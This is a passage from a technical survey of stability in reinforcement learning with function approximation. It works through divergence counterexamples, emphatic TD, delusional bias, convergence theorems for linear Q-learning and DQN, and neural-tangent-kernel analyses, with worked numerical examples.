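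The result does not cover off-policy data, on which a ReLU network can diverge. An example is a network with one hidden unit, V = a · max(0, bx), where the input x is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. For positive a and b, this is the two-state approximator with θ = ab. In the limit of small steps and with equal weights on the states, θ grows at a relative rate of (3γ − 2.5)(a² + b²), which is positive for the same discounts, those above 5/6. This rate increases as the network's weights grow.

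Brandfonbrener and Bruna also extend the spiral to a wide class of environments. Whenever the average tabular update has a non-real eigenvalue, so the values rotate as they converge, some smooth approximator diverges from every starting point. This approximator can have many parameters, as long as its gradients do not span every direction in which the values can change. The environment can therefore be quite ordinary, although the approximator is specially constructed.

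### When the average update contracts and the samples grow

Emphatic TD (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2016) corrects the off-policy weighting by multiplying each update by a trace F, which estimates how much the evaluated policy would rely on the current state. At every step F becomes 1 + γρF, where ρ is the importance ratio of the last action. This makes the average update stable for linear approximators. *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning* (Yu, 2016) cites an earlier proof that, with step sizes that shrink to zero, the algorithm converges with probability 1 under off-policy data.

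*Regularized Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a two-state problem in which the average emphatic update contracts, but the sampled updates grow without bound when the step size is constant, as it is in most deep RL code.

The two-state example with features 1 and 2 has the same property. If the data-gathering policy moves to each state with equal probability, ρ is 2 for a move to state 2 and 0 for a move to state 1. At γ = 0.99, the average trace weights reduce the share of state 1 from 50% to 0.5%, well below the 3.9% limit. With a step size of 0.01, the average update multiplies θ by 0.965.

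A single run behaves differently from the average. Leaving state 1 for state 2 multiplies θ by 1.0196. Staying in state 2 multiplies it by 1 − 0.0008F, which is close to 1 unless the trace F is large. F resets to 1 with every move to state 1 and otherwise nearly doubles, so it exceeds 900 only after nine moves to state 2 in a row. Most of the shrinkage in the average comes from such rare streaks. But in a single run, once F exceeds 2,500, the update overshoots zero and leaves θ farther from zero than before.

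Whether θ grows depends on the product of all these random factors, and the average factor does not reliably predict the size of that product. For example, a factor that is 2 or −1.5 with equal probability averages 0.25, yet every step increases the magnitude of θ, by a geometric mean of about 1.73. Long-run growth is determined by the mean logarithm of the factor's absolute value, called the top Lyapunov exponent. When θ is a vector, the factors are matrices, and the exponent is the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of their product's size. Typically, θ grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

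In the two-state example, each return to state 1 resets the trace, so the exponent follows from one cycle between returns. Summing the logarithms of the factors, weighted by their probabilities, gives the following:

| Step size | Average update multiplies θ by | Typical behaviour of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.965 | Doubles about every 530 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.9965 | Roughly constant |
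| 0.0001 | 0.99965 | Halves about every 53,000 steps |

At the smallest step size, the average update alone would halve θ in about 2,000 steps, so the sampled run converges far more slowly than the average update does. The variance of the trace is infinite at all three step sizes, so it can't determine whether θ grows or decays. Wang also establishes this separation between infinite variance and divergence.

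### How small steps and long blocks restore stability

Small steps help because the product of many factors 1 − ηaₜ is close to 1 − η(a₁ + … + aₙ) when ηn is small. Over a long enough block of steps, the sum is close to n times the average of a. If the average is positive, the block shrinks the error even though some steps enlarge it.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, an ordinary TD update at state 1 multiplies θ by 1 + 0.98η, and one at state 2 multiplies it by 1 − 0.04η. If one update in a hundred is at state 1, a block of a hundred updates changes θ by a relative amount of about 0.98η − 99 × 0.04η = −2.98η, so the block contracts even though the update at state 1 does not.

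*Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling* (Zeng, Zhang and Shao, 2026) proves this kind of contraction over blocks for linear TD on a single stream of experience. The proof requires a stable average update, a Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state decays geometrically, a sufficiently small step size and bounded individual updates. Emphatic TD violates the last condition because its trace is unbounded.

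Even then, the parameters keep fluctuating, as table entries do under a constant step size, and their mean generally differs from the solution of the projected Bellman equation. Zeng and colleagues reduce this bias by running the learner at several step sizes on the same data and combining the results. With step sizes η and 2η, for example, they take twice the estimate from η minus the estimate from 2η.

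Wang modifies emphatic TD by storing part of each update and releasing it later, leaving the trace unchanged. The modified algorithm provably converges when the step sizes shrink suitably. With constant step sizes, the stability proof is conditional, though Wang certifies a negative exponent for the two-state problem and for one setting of Baird's star. The evidence that unmodified emphatic TD grows on Baird's star is numerical. In paired experiments with 10,000 runs, the benefit of the modification depended on the task.

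DQN, SAC and TD3 use neither importance ratios nor traces, so this failure does not carry over to them, but the gap between average and sampled updates does. Any theorem that replaces samples with averages, as the analysis of SAC by Zorba and Valko does, needs a separate argument for the sampled loop. Averaging over minibatches narrows the gap. In the example with factors of 2 and −1.5, averaging two independent samples per step changes the typical factor per step from 1.73 (growth) to 0.66 (shrinkage).

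### Delusional bias

The maximum in the DQN target also allows values to converge to misleading numbers, a failure that Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. The maximum picks the best action in each next state separately, but the approximator may be unable to represent a greedy policy that makes all those choices together.

Suppose the agent can go left or right in two states, X and Y. In X, left ends the episode with a reward of 2, and right leads to Y with no reward. In Y, left ends the episode with a reward of 10, and right ends it with no reward. The approximator has a free baseline for each state but one shared parameter for the advantage of right over left, so its greedy policy must choose the same direction in both states. The optimal policy goes right in X and left in Y, which no representable greedy policy does.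 The best representable greedy policy goes left in X and earns 2.

With γ = 0.9 and equal weights on all four state-action pairs, repeated backup and regression converge to an advantage of −3.06 for going right, so the agent goes left everywhere. The target for (X, right) is still backed up from the estimate for going left in Y, which is 6.53, giving a target of 5.88. This inflates the estimate for (X, left) to 5.47, although its true value is 2.

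The error can change the agent's choice one step earlier. Suppose a state W, whose values are stored in separate table entries, offers a choice between a reward of 4 and a move to X. The move appears to be worth 0.9 × 5.47 = 4.92, so the agent goes to X and gets a discounted return of 1.8 instead of 4. A target consistent with the policy class would be computed for an agent that goes right in Y whenever it goes right in X, which would give (X, right) a value of 0. The regression would then estimate (X, left) at 4, the move from W would be valued at 3.6, and the agent would correctly take the reward of 4.

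Lu and colleagues propose backups that record which policies each value assumes, and combine only values whose assumptions are compatible. They prove that these backups remove the bias and that the number of records stays polynomial under general conditions. They also argue that the bias can cause wrong values, instability and divergence.

TD3 and SAC have some protection because a single policy network supplies all the next actions in a target, so those actions are representable together. Their critics may still retain values learned under earlier policies.

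### How far the examples reach

The two-state problem shows that a loop can diverge even when its backup is a contraction and its approximator can represent the true values. Baird's star shows that this can happen even when the approximator can represent every function, and the spiral shows that it can happen with on-policy data if the approximator is nonlinear. A convergence proof for DQN, SAC or TD3 must therefore use some further property of the network, the data or the optimiser.

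These counterexamples do not establish that the algorithms diverge on Atari or simulated robots. They leave out most of what happens during training on those tasks, and small changes to a setup can reverse the result. For example, a longer interval between target copies prevents divergence on Baird's star. A failed run on a real task may also have other causes, such as poor exploration.

Researchers often describe these constructions as artificial. Asadi and colleagues call the examples contrived and write that divergence is rare in practice, even with complicated approximators. Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe their generalised spiral as somewhat pathological. The description fits the spiral well, since it diverges only if its curve winds in the same direction as the chain's rotation, and modest changes to the chain stop the divergence.

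In the two-state problem, an update at one state widens the gap between that state's value and its target whenever it raises the discounted value of the next state by more than it raises the state's own value. At γ = 0.99, this happens with a linear feature that is just over 1% larger at the next state. Consecutive screens in a game look almost alike, so a network that generalises will often change both values together. Training on the next state itself usually contains the effect, but a replay memory filled by old policies may hold too few transitions from that state. Controlled experiments are needed to show how often this leads to divergence in practice.

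The examples also prompted researchers to design algorithms with stronger guarantees. Gradient TD methods follow the gradient of a fixed objective, but they require a second set of weights and a second step size. Wang, Zou and Zhou (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation*, prove that one of these methods, TDC, approaches a stationary point of its objective with off-policy data and a smooth nonlinear approximator, at a rate of roughly one over the square root of the number of steps. A stationary point may not be the best solution. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* notes that ordinary TD is easy to use and typically works but sometimes fails, while the methods with guarantees can be difficult to use.

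## Theorems for linear function approximation

A linear approximator computes each value as a weighted sum of fixed features, Q_θ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ. Training changes only the weights θ, so a given change in θ has the same effect on the values throughout training, and the analysis reduces to studying a few matrices. Training can still diverge, as it does in the two-state problem and Baird's star, which both use linear approximators. Any convergence theorem therefore needs a condition on the data or a change to the algorithm.

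### Evaluating a policy on its own data

Suppose a fixed policy π gathers the data, and let μ(s,a) be the long-run frequency with which it visits each pair. Write ‖Q‖_μ for the square root of Σ μ(s,a) Q(s,a)², the norm in which the projection Π finds the closest representable function. The backup T^π contracts in this norm as well as in the sup norm:

```
‖T^πQ − T^πQ′‖²_μ
  = γ² Σ μ(s,a) (E[Q(s′,a′) − Q′(s′,a′)])²    the rewards cancel
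  ≤ γ² Σ μ(s,a) E[(Q(s′,a′) − Q′(s′,a′))²]    a squared average is at most the average square
  = γ² ‖Q − Q′‖²_μ                            next pairs have the same frequencies as current pairs
```

Only the last line requires on-policy data. With such data, the pair that follows a visited pair is the next one visited, so in the long run both have frequencies μ. Projection onto a linear class never increases distances in this norm, so ΠT^π is also a γ-contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

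With off-policy data, some state-action pairs may appear more often as successors than in the data itself. If they do so by a factor of at most c, the last line becomes cγ²‖Q − Q′‖²_μ, and the proof still gives a contraction only if c is below 1/γ². At γ = 0.99, that allows an excess of 2%. In the two-state problem, state 1 may then supply up to 2.0% of the data. The exact limit is 3.9%, so the condition is stricter than necessary but of the right order. In SAC and TD3, the replay memory may not contain the current actor's action in the next state, and then no finite c exists.

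TD learning takes small steps instead of solving each regression. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the contraction is enough for it to converge too. The average TD update points towards the fixed-point weights θ_∞, since its inner product with θ_∞ − θ is at least (1 − γ)‖Q_θ − Q_θ∞‖²_μ. Small steps therefore reduce the distance to θ_∞ on average, and stochastic approximation theory extends this result to samples from a single infinite trajectory.

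Their theorem covers TD(λ), whose targets mix one, two, three or more steps of real reward with weights proportional to 1, λ, λ² and so on. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target that DQN uses. The theorem assumes a finite Markov chain that is aperiodic and visits every state with positive long-run frequency, linearly independent features, and predetermined step sizes that never increase, have an infinite sum and have a finite sum of squares. The weights then converge with probability 1, and the limit satisfies

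‖V_limit − V^π‖_μ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) · ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖_μ.

The right-hand norm is the smallest error that any choice of weights can achieve. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of it is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. If the features can represent V^π exactly, the error is zero for every λ.

For λ = 0, a short argument gives a much smaller factor. The difference V_limit − ΠV^π lies in the linear class and ΠV^π − V^π is perpendicular to it, so their squared norms sum to ‖V_limit − V^π‖²_μ. The contraction bounds ‖V_limit − ΠV^π‖_μ by γ‖V_limit − V^π‖_μ. Rearranging gives a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1 at γ = 0.99.

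This theorem covers the whole sampled learning loop. It shows that the parameters and values converge, and that the limit is near the true values in a stated norm. But the norm gives no weight to actions the policy never takes. If the learner estimates action values for a deterministic policy from that policy's own data, the data contain only one action in each state, and the theorem does not bound the errors for the other actions. The agent needs accurate values for those actions to improve the policy.

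### Why the maximum breaks the argument

The second line of the proof fails when T replaces T^π, because the largest gap between Q and Q′ over the actions in a state can be much larger than the average gap over the actions in the data. If the data-gathering policy gives every action a probability of at least b, the squared largest gap is at most 1/b times the average squared gap. T therefore multiplies distances in the μ norm by at most γ/√b, which guarantees a contraction when γ < √b. For a policy that picks actions uniformly, this condition requires γ below 0.71 with two actions and below 0.24 with the 18 actions of the full Atari controller.

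T is still a γ-contraction in the sup norm, but projection can expand that norm, so neither norm gives a contraction for ΠT at realistic discount factors. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro's theorem for a fixed data-gathering policy avoids this problem by adding conditions, which Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, describe as very difficult to verify.

The data distribution μ also depends on the policy. Under ε-greedy exploration, μ and the average update both jump when a small change in θ alters which action has the highest estimated value.

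### The projected Bellman equation

If Q-learning with a linear approximator settles anywhere under a fixed data distribution, its average update there must be zero. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that for linearly independent features and data covering every pair, this is equivalent to the projected Bellman equation

Q_θ = ΠTQ_θ.

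A solution is a function that stays the same after a Bellman backup followed by a regression. On-policy evaluation always has exactly one solution, but control may have none or several, even with one state and one weight.

Let two actions, left and right, both lead back to the same state and earn the same reward r. Their features are 1 and 2, so their estimated values are θ and 2θ. With γ = 0.9, both true values are 10r. If a random policy gathers the data, the average update is

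f(θ) = 1.5r + 1.35 · max(θ, 2θ) − 2.5θ,

which equals 1.5r + 0.2θ for positive θ and 1.5r − 1.15θ for negative θ.

With r = 1, f is positive everywhere, so the equation has no solution and θ grows without bound. With r = −1, the equation has two solutions, θ = −1.3 and θ = 7.5. The first attracts nearby weights and the second repels them, so a run that starts above 7.5 diverges. A run that starts below 7.5 converges to θ = −1.3, which gives value estimates of −1.3 and −2.6, although both true values are −10.

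Mehta and Meyn analyze the general one-weight case for non-negative features and a training policy that does not depend on θ. There is either one stable solution, two solutions of which one is unstable, or no solution. Their proposition swaps the sign conditions for the last two cases, but their numerical example agrees with the signs found here.

An algorithm can fail to converge even when the solution is unique. Lee and Lim compare repeated full regressions, which resemble DQN with a very long interval between target copies, with Q-learning that takes one average step at a time. In their first example, two states have features 1 and −10. The regressions diverge, multiplying θ by −4.03 each round, while a single Q-learning step of size 0.1 lands exactly on the solution. In their second example, a state with feature 10 leads to itself. The regressions converge, multiplying θ by 0.9 each round,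 while Q-learning steps of size 0.5 multiply it by −4. Q-learning diverges in this example because the step is too large, and smaller steps fix the problem.

### Bounded weights without changes to the algorithm

The one-state example diverges at r = 1 with random data, but it can converge if the agent mostly follows its own estimates. When θ is positive, "right" has the higher estimated value. If the agent takes it with probability 1 − ε/2, the slope of f for positive θ becomes −0.4 + 0.6ε, which is negative for every ε below 2/3. At ε = 0.1 the estimates converge to 5.7 and 11.5. The target now bootstraps from the most common action in the data, so the update behaves almost like on-policy evaluation.

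Meyn (2024) proves a theorem about this effect in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent follows a "tamed Gibbs" policy. With probability ε it draws an action from a fixed distribution, and otherwise it uses a softmax that favours actions with better estimated values. The sharpness of the softmax is inversely proportional to the size of θ, so multiplying large weights by ten leaves the policy essentially unchanged. If ε is small enough, the softmax is sharp enough, and pure exploration reaches enough of the environment to tell the features apart, then θ eventually stays within a fixed radius with probability 1, whatever its starting value. The projected Bellman equation also has at least one solution under this policy.

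How small ε must be depends on the problem. In the one-state example at γ = 0.99, the slope is −0.04 + 0.51ε, so the weights are stable only if ε is below about 0.08. An exploration rate of 0.1 would let them grow.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Linear Q-Learning*, add a rate at which the expected squared size of the weights falls until it is below a constant. They use a similar exploring softmax policy with an adaptive temperature and leave the Q-learning update unchanged. Their main technical step handles a policy, and therefore a data stream, that changes as quickly as the weights. An earlier analysis obtained similar results only when the data stream changed much more slowly. The same method gives a rate for tabular Q-learning with a softmax policy that changes with the table. The Lean formalisation leaves out policies that change in this way.

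Neither theorem shows that the weights converge to a point. Both would hold even if the weights kept changing forever, with values in the millions, as long as the radius were large enough. Because the bound applies to the weights, it gives no information about how good the policy is.

Mehta and Meyn examine how much more one can prove under the tamed Gibbs policy. With a single weight, θ converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions, and different runs may reach different ones. With two weights, the general theory no longer rules out a permanent cycle, and with three or more, the behaviour can be even more complicated.

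They also construct a problem in which an approximator with two weights can represent Q* exactly, but learning can still fail. There are two states and two actions, γ is 0.75, and the agent minimises costs. The first feature is Q* itself. The second, Q♦, is the optimal value function for costs that differ from the true ones only at the two state-action pairs that the greedy policy for Q♦ avoids.

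An agent with weights near (0, 1) therefore acts greedily on Q♦ and collects data on which Q♦ satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. With Mehta and Meyn's exploration rate of 0.001, only about one step in 2,000 visits a state-action pair where Q♦ violates the equation. The projected Bellman equation has two solutions, (1, 0) and approximately (0.008, 0.994), and both attract nearby weights. Of 500 runs of 5,000 steps from a starting point chosen to lie between them, about half ended near each. From the first state, the second solution's policy has a long-run cost of 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

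Purely random training removes the bad solution in this problem, and the average update then leads to Q* from any start. Mehta and Meyn say that no theory explains why, and random training made their one-weight examples unstable. Because no single run is reliable, they suggest training several times and keeping the policy that performs best. Minimising the squared Bellman error instead of using the usual update doesn't help, since that objective has two local minima on the same problem.

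### A certificate from the joint spectral radius

Lee and Lim look for conditions under which the weights do converge to a single solution. Their starting point is that the difference between two maxima, max Q_θ(s,·) − max Q_θ′(s,·), always lies between the smallest and the largest difference at any one action. Some weighted average over actions therefore reproduces it exactly. It follows that one average Q-learning step with step size α changes the difference θ − θ′ by a matrix that depends on a policy,

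A_π = I − α Σ μ(s,a) φ(s,a) [φ(s,a) − γ E φ(s′,π(s′))]ᵀ,

or by a weighted average of such matrices. The maximum has become a switch between linear maps.

Lee and Lim prove that if the joint spectral radius of these matrices is below 1, the average update is a contraction in a norm built from the matrices. The projected Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, and the average update converges to it geometrically from any starting point.

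The result for sampled updates assumes that each pair is drawn independently from a fixed distribution covering every pair. With a constant step size α, the expected error then falls to a floor that shrinks at least as fast as √α as α decreases. A certificate that holds at one step size also holds at all smaller ones.

The certificate needs one matrix for every deterministic policy, so ten states with four actions require about a million matrices. In the one-state example, the matrix for "right" is the number 1 + 0.2α, which exceeds 1 at every step size, so the certificate correctly fails. The certificate can also fail when learning converges. Lee and Lim describe a one-state problem with features 1 and −2 in which the two multipliers are 0.397 and −1.304. The second applies only when θ is negative, and applying it makes θ positive, so the iteration uses it at most once and θ then shrinks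 to zero.

### Modifications that restore convergence

Other researchers change the algorithm to guarantee that it converges, or at least stays bounded. Each change affects the solution as well as the stability, as the one-state example with r = 1 and random data shows. Both actions in that example have a true value of 10, the best linear fit gives 6 and 12, and plain Q-learning diverges.

| Method | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
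|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Diverges | Diverges |
| Target network, regularisation weight 0.25 | 30 | 60 |
| Target network, regularisation weight 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Target network, values clipped at ±10 | 6 | 10 |
| Target network, values clipped at ±100 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Target network and a second weight | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient descent on the projected Bellman error | 0 | 0 |

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), by Shangtong Zhang and colleagues, combines a slowly updated target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Two projections keep the target weights within a fixed ball. The paper's algorithms converge for evaluation and control, even when the data-gathering policy changes during training.

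They converge to the solution of a regularised equation, which may be far from the solution of the original problem. In the one-state example, a penalty of weight ω turns each regression into θ ← (1.5 + 2.7θ)/(2.5 + ω). This contracts when ω exceeds 0.2, and its fixed point is 1.5/(ω − 0.2). A penalty just above the threshold gives huge estimates, and a large one pushes them all towards zero. At ω = 0.25, the estimates are worse than they would be with every weight at zero. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che et al., 2024) cites an earlier proof that regularised solutions can be worse than a zero initialisation.

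Clipping, or truncation, keeps value estimates within ±R_max/(1 − γ), since true values cannot be larger in size. Mehta and Meyn credit Chen, Clarke and Maguluri with showing that a target network with truncation eliminates divergence, but note that their convergence claim is limited to the tabular case. Outside that case, the recursion for inexact backups bounds the long-run error only in terms of the largest gap between the clipped fit and the exact backup over all state-action pairs. That gap can shrink to zero with a table but not with a restricted function class.

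The clipping level can also determine the result. In the one-state example, if the designer knows that rewards never exceed 1, the limit is ±10 and the result is close to the best fit. If the designer allows for rewards up to 10, the limit is ±100, and the estimates rise to that limit and stay there.

Che and colleagues study models with more weights than distinct data points, which can match every target exactly. The extra weights alone do not ensure convergence, since their over-parameterised TD learner still diverges on Baird's star. Adding a target network gives a condition for convergence, which is simple to derive when each regression starts from zero weights and fits its targets exactly. The value at each next state-action pair is then a fixed linear combination of the values at the pairs in the data. If the absolute coefficients in each combination sum to less than 1/γ, the update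 from one regression to the next is a contraction in the sup norm.

A next pair that is in the data has a single coefficient of 1, so it always meets the condition. The condition can fail only through extrapolation, as in the two-state problem with data only from state 1, where the coefficient is 2.

One drawback is the size of the linear model, which needs more than a million weights for a replay memory of a million distinct pairs. Another is that a perfect fit reproduces the noise in the data, so the learner converges to the values of the recorded sample, as a tabular learner does when it replays a fixed memory.

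Gradient TD methods keep the linear function class and use gradient descent on the projected Bellman error, the distance between Q_θ and ΠTQ_θ. For a fixed policy and a linear approximator, this makes off-policy learning converge, but the solution may be useless. In the one-state example, evaluating the policy that always goes right gives the equation 1.5 + 0.2θ = 0, so θ = −7.5. This values "right" at −15, although every step earns a reward of 1 and the true value is 10. The on-policy error bound rules out such a result, but no comparable bound holds for arbitrary off-policy data. For control, the projected Bellman equation has no solution in this example, and the projected error is smallest at θ = 0.

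Lee (2026) leaves the objective unchanged, with no penalty or clipping. The paper analyzes Q-learning with a linear approximator and a target network that is either copied periodically, as in DQN, or updated slowly, as in SAC and TD3. Under explicit conditions on the matrices and the step size, both kinds of target can guarantee convergence to the exact projected solution. The main results concern average updates. The conditions must exclude problems such as the one-state example at r = 1, which has no solution.

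### Where linear DQN ends up

These results leave open whether a solution of the projected Bellman equation gives a good policy. Gopalan and Thoppe tested this for DQN by checking whether the final policy was better than the initial one, as it ought to be for any learning method. In their numerical experiments, DQN often returned a worse policy than it started with, even when it could see every state and action infinitely often, a condition under which tabular Q-learning converges to Q*.

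To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe analyse linear DQN, which keeps ε-greedy exploration, the replay memory and the target network but replaces the neural network with fixed features. They divide the space of weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Inside a region the ε-greedy policy is constant, so the average update is a linear function of θ. The average update jumps at a boundary between regions, so convergence theory for smooth updates does not apply. They therefore use a differential inclusion, a differential equation that allows a set of directions at each point. On a boundary, this set contains every weighted average of the updates on either side.

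Gopalan and Thoppe assume linearly independent features and suitably shrinking step sizes, with the target weights adjusting faster than the main ones. They prove that if the weights stay bounded, then with probability 1 the weights converge to a set that solutions of the differential inclusion never leave, such as an equilibrium or a cycle. In the tabular case, that set contains only Q*. With other features, the limit points are fixed points of projected Bellman operators, which need not give optimal or even nearly optimal policies. They also give a case in which linear DQN always ends with the worst policy.

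The one-state example can produce the same outcome. Suppose left earns a reward of 2 and right earns 1, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Always going left is worth 20 and always going right is worth 10. For positive θ the agent prefers right, and the average update is 2 − 0.34θ. For negative θ it prefers left, and the average update is 2 − 0.205θ, which is always positive there. Every run therefore ends near θ = 5.9, with estimates of 5.9 for left and 11.8 for right. Both the weights and the values converge, but an agent that starts with a negative weight begins with the optimal policy and loses it through training.

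Changing the rewards to 1 for left and −1 for right puts the limit on the boundary between the two greedy policies. The update is now 0.85 − 0.205θ for negative θ and −1.85 − 0.34θ for positive θ, so it moves the weight toward 0 from both sides. The weight and both estimates converge to 0, but the greedy policy keeps switching between the better action and the worse one. For the updates to balance, the weight must be negative, where the agent prefers left, about 69% of the time.

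The limiting inclusion does not depend on the length of the replay memory, the refresh rate of the target network or the step sizes. According to Gopalan and Thoppe, tuning these settings cannot change the set of possible limits, although it can affect which one a particular run reaches. Lee finds that target updates can produce convergence, but under different assumptions. In Gopalan and Thoppe's setting, the main weights move ever more slowly, until the target weights follow them almost exactly and the target network has no effect. A DQN run with a constant step size and a fixed copying interval never reaches that regime, so its target network can still affect whether the weights converge.

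## Theorems for neural networks

A linear approximator has fixed features. In a neural network, the gradient ∇Q(s,a;θ) acts as a feature vector, since it determines how a small change in the weights alters the value of a state-action pair, but it changes during training. Researchers handle this by analysing one small step at a time, assuming that every regression reaches its optimum, or making the network so wide that its gradients hardly change.

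### One update, to first order

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, start from the average DQN update without a target network. Number the state-action pairs, and let μ_i be the share of the data that comes from pair i. With step size α, the weights change by α Σ μ_j (TQ − Q)_j ∇Q_j. If the step is small, the value of pair i changes by the inner product of ∇Q_i with that change, so the new values are approximately

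(UQ)_i = Q_i + α Σ_j K_ij μ_j (TQ − Q)_j, with K_ij = ∇Q_i · ∇Q_j.

In matrix form this is UQ = Q + αKD(TQ − Q), where D is the diagonal matrix of the frequencies μ_i and K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). K_ij measures how strongly an update at pair j changes the value of pair i. For a table, K is the identity matrix. For a linear approximator, K_ij is the inner product of the feature vectors of pairs i and j, and the formula is exact. Each part of the deadly triad corresponds to a term in the formula, with K coming from function approximation, D from the data and TQ from bootstrapping.

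Now take two functions Q and Q′ with largest gap d, and write x = Q − Q′ and y = TQ − TQ′. No entry of x exceeds d in size, and no entry of y exceeds γd. Then:

```
(UQ − UQ′)_i
  = (1 − αK_ii μ_i) x_i + αK_ii μ_i y_i + α Σ_{j≠i} K_ij μ_j (y_j − x_j)

|(UQ − UQ′)_i|
  ≤ d [1 − α(1 − γ) K_ii μ_i + α(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| μ_j]
```

The last line needs αK_ii μ_i ≤ 1, which limits the step size. The bracket is then below 1 for every pair, and U is a sup-norm contraction, if

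(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| μ_j < (1 − γ) K_ii μ_i for every i.

The paper prints this condition with ≤, but equality gives only a non-expansion.

The sum on the left is the total influence of all other pairs on pair i, and the term on the right is the pair's influence on itself. The total influence of the other pairs must therefore stay below a fraction (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the pair's own, which is 5.3% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99. With 1,000 equally sampled pairs and γ = 0.99, the condition allows an update at one pair to change another pair's value, on average, by only about five millionths as much as its own. If pair i appears in the data a hundred times less often than its neighbour, the neighbour's permitted influence on i is a hundred times smaller. If pair i never appears, the right-hand side is zero and the condition fails.

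Baird's star violates the condition by a wide margin. Its feature vectors give a cross-influence of 140% of self-influence at each of the six outer states and 240% at state 7.

But a violation does not imply divergence. Suppose that state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads to itself, that the data contain both equally often, and that each state has a self-influence of 1 and a cross-influence of k on the other. At γ = 0.99 the condition requires k < 0.005, but the eigenvalues of K(I − γP), where P is the transition matrix, show that updates with a small step size converge for every k from 0 up to 1. The condition can fail even at γ = 0, where the update is ordinary regression without bootstrapping.

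Any kernel that satisfies the condition is invertible, because each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The approximator therefore needs at least as many weights as there are state-action pairs. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and observe that it in effect requires the algorithm to behave as if it had a table.

For a network, this result falls short of a convergence theorem in two further ways. The formula omits terms of order α², and both K and D change at every step. Because every map U leaves Q* unchanged, Achiam and colleagues rely on their theorem about sequences of contractions with a common fixed point. That theorem needs the contraction factors to stay below some constant less than 1, a condition missing from the printed statement. If successive steps multiply the error by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on,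 every step is a contraction, yet the error never falls below half its initial size. Achiam and colleagues do not claim that DQN meets these requirements. They say that the updates of common networks are unlikely to be contractions and that a network may be unable to express Q*.

### An algorithm that cancels cross-influence

One remedy suggested by the formula is to choose the weight change so that the values move as they would in a table. Suppose a minibatch contains two pairs with self-influence 1 and cross-influence 0.5. The first estimate is 1 below its target and the second is correct. An ordinary gradient step raises the first value but also raises the second by half as much, which introduces an error. If the learner replaces the errors (1, 0) with (4/3, −2/3), the spillovers cancel and only the first value changes.

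Preconditioned Q-Networks (PreQN), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on this idea, finds the replacement errors Z by solving KZ = TQ − Q for each minibatch. If the cosine between the resulting change in the batch's values and TQ − Q is below 0.97, the algorithm shrinks the step and tries again. The correction covers only state-action pairs in the batch, so an update can still change the next-state values used to compute the targets.

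PreQN has no target network, uses a single critic, and trains it with plain gradient steps instead of the Adam optimiser. An actor chooses the actions, as in TD3. On five simulated robot tasks with seven random seeds each, PreQN performed comparably to TD3 and a fixed-temperature SAC, doing better on some tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, and worse on Hopper. It ran more than 50% slower than SAC.

Networks with sine activations gave the best results. With ReLU activations, PreQN sometimes diverged, and lowering the learning rate fixed this but considerably reduced performance. ReLU may have done worse because ReLU networks commonly had the highest ratio of cross-influence to self-influence at initialisation, while sine networks had a low ratio. The ratio also rose with depth but had no clear relation to width. However, cross-influence does not fully explain performance. TD3 with sine activations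 moved its values more directly towards their targets than TD3 with ReLU, yet generally earned lower returns, possibly because the researchers had not retuned its other settings.

### Fitted Q-iteration with solved regressions

Fan and colleagues avoid analyzing the dynamics of training by reducing DQN to fitted Q-iteration, with one regression on n new samples each time the target network is updated. Their theorem relies on four main assumptions.

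- **Independent samples.** Each round draws its state-action pairs independently from one fixed distribution, whereas a replay memory changes with the policy.
- **Solved regressions.** Every fit reaches the global optimum. Fan and colleagues make this assumption because they focus on the statistics and leave optimisation aside.
- **Representable targets.** The backup Tf of any network f in the class must be a composition of smooth functions, which suitable networks can approximate closely. This holds if rewards and transitions are smooth enough.
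- **Data coverage.** No sequence of policies may lead to state-action pairs that are much too rare in the data.

Suppose Tf has smoothness β (β = 1 means roughly that its slope is bounded), states have r coordinates, there are |A| actions, and rewards are at most R_max in size. After k rounds, the greedy policy's loss, averaged over a chosen distribution of starting pairs, is at most

C · φ · |A| · γ/(1 − γ)² · n^(−β/(2β+r)) + 4γ^(k+1) R_max/(1 − γ)²,

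up to logarithms of n. C is a constant and φ measures coverage.

The first term is the statistical error, which combines the network's error in approximating the backup with the noise from using n samples. More rounds do not reduce it. The second term is the algorithmic error, which shrinks with each round because the exact backup is a contraction. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it starts near 40,000 and falls below 1 after 1,054 rounds.

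The statistical error depends strongly on the number of state coordinates. With β = 1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples for the eight coordinates of Lunar Lander, and 2^28,226 times as many for the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari input. No method can improve on this rate for smooth functions in general, but real problems may have more structure. If the backup is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate, halving the error takes eight times as many samples, regardless of the number of coordinates.

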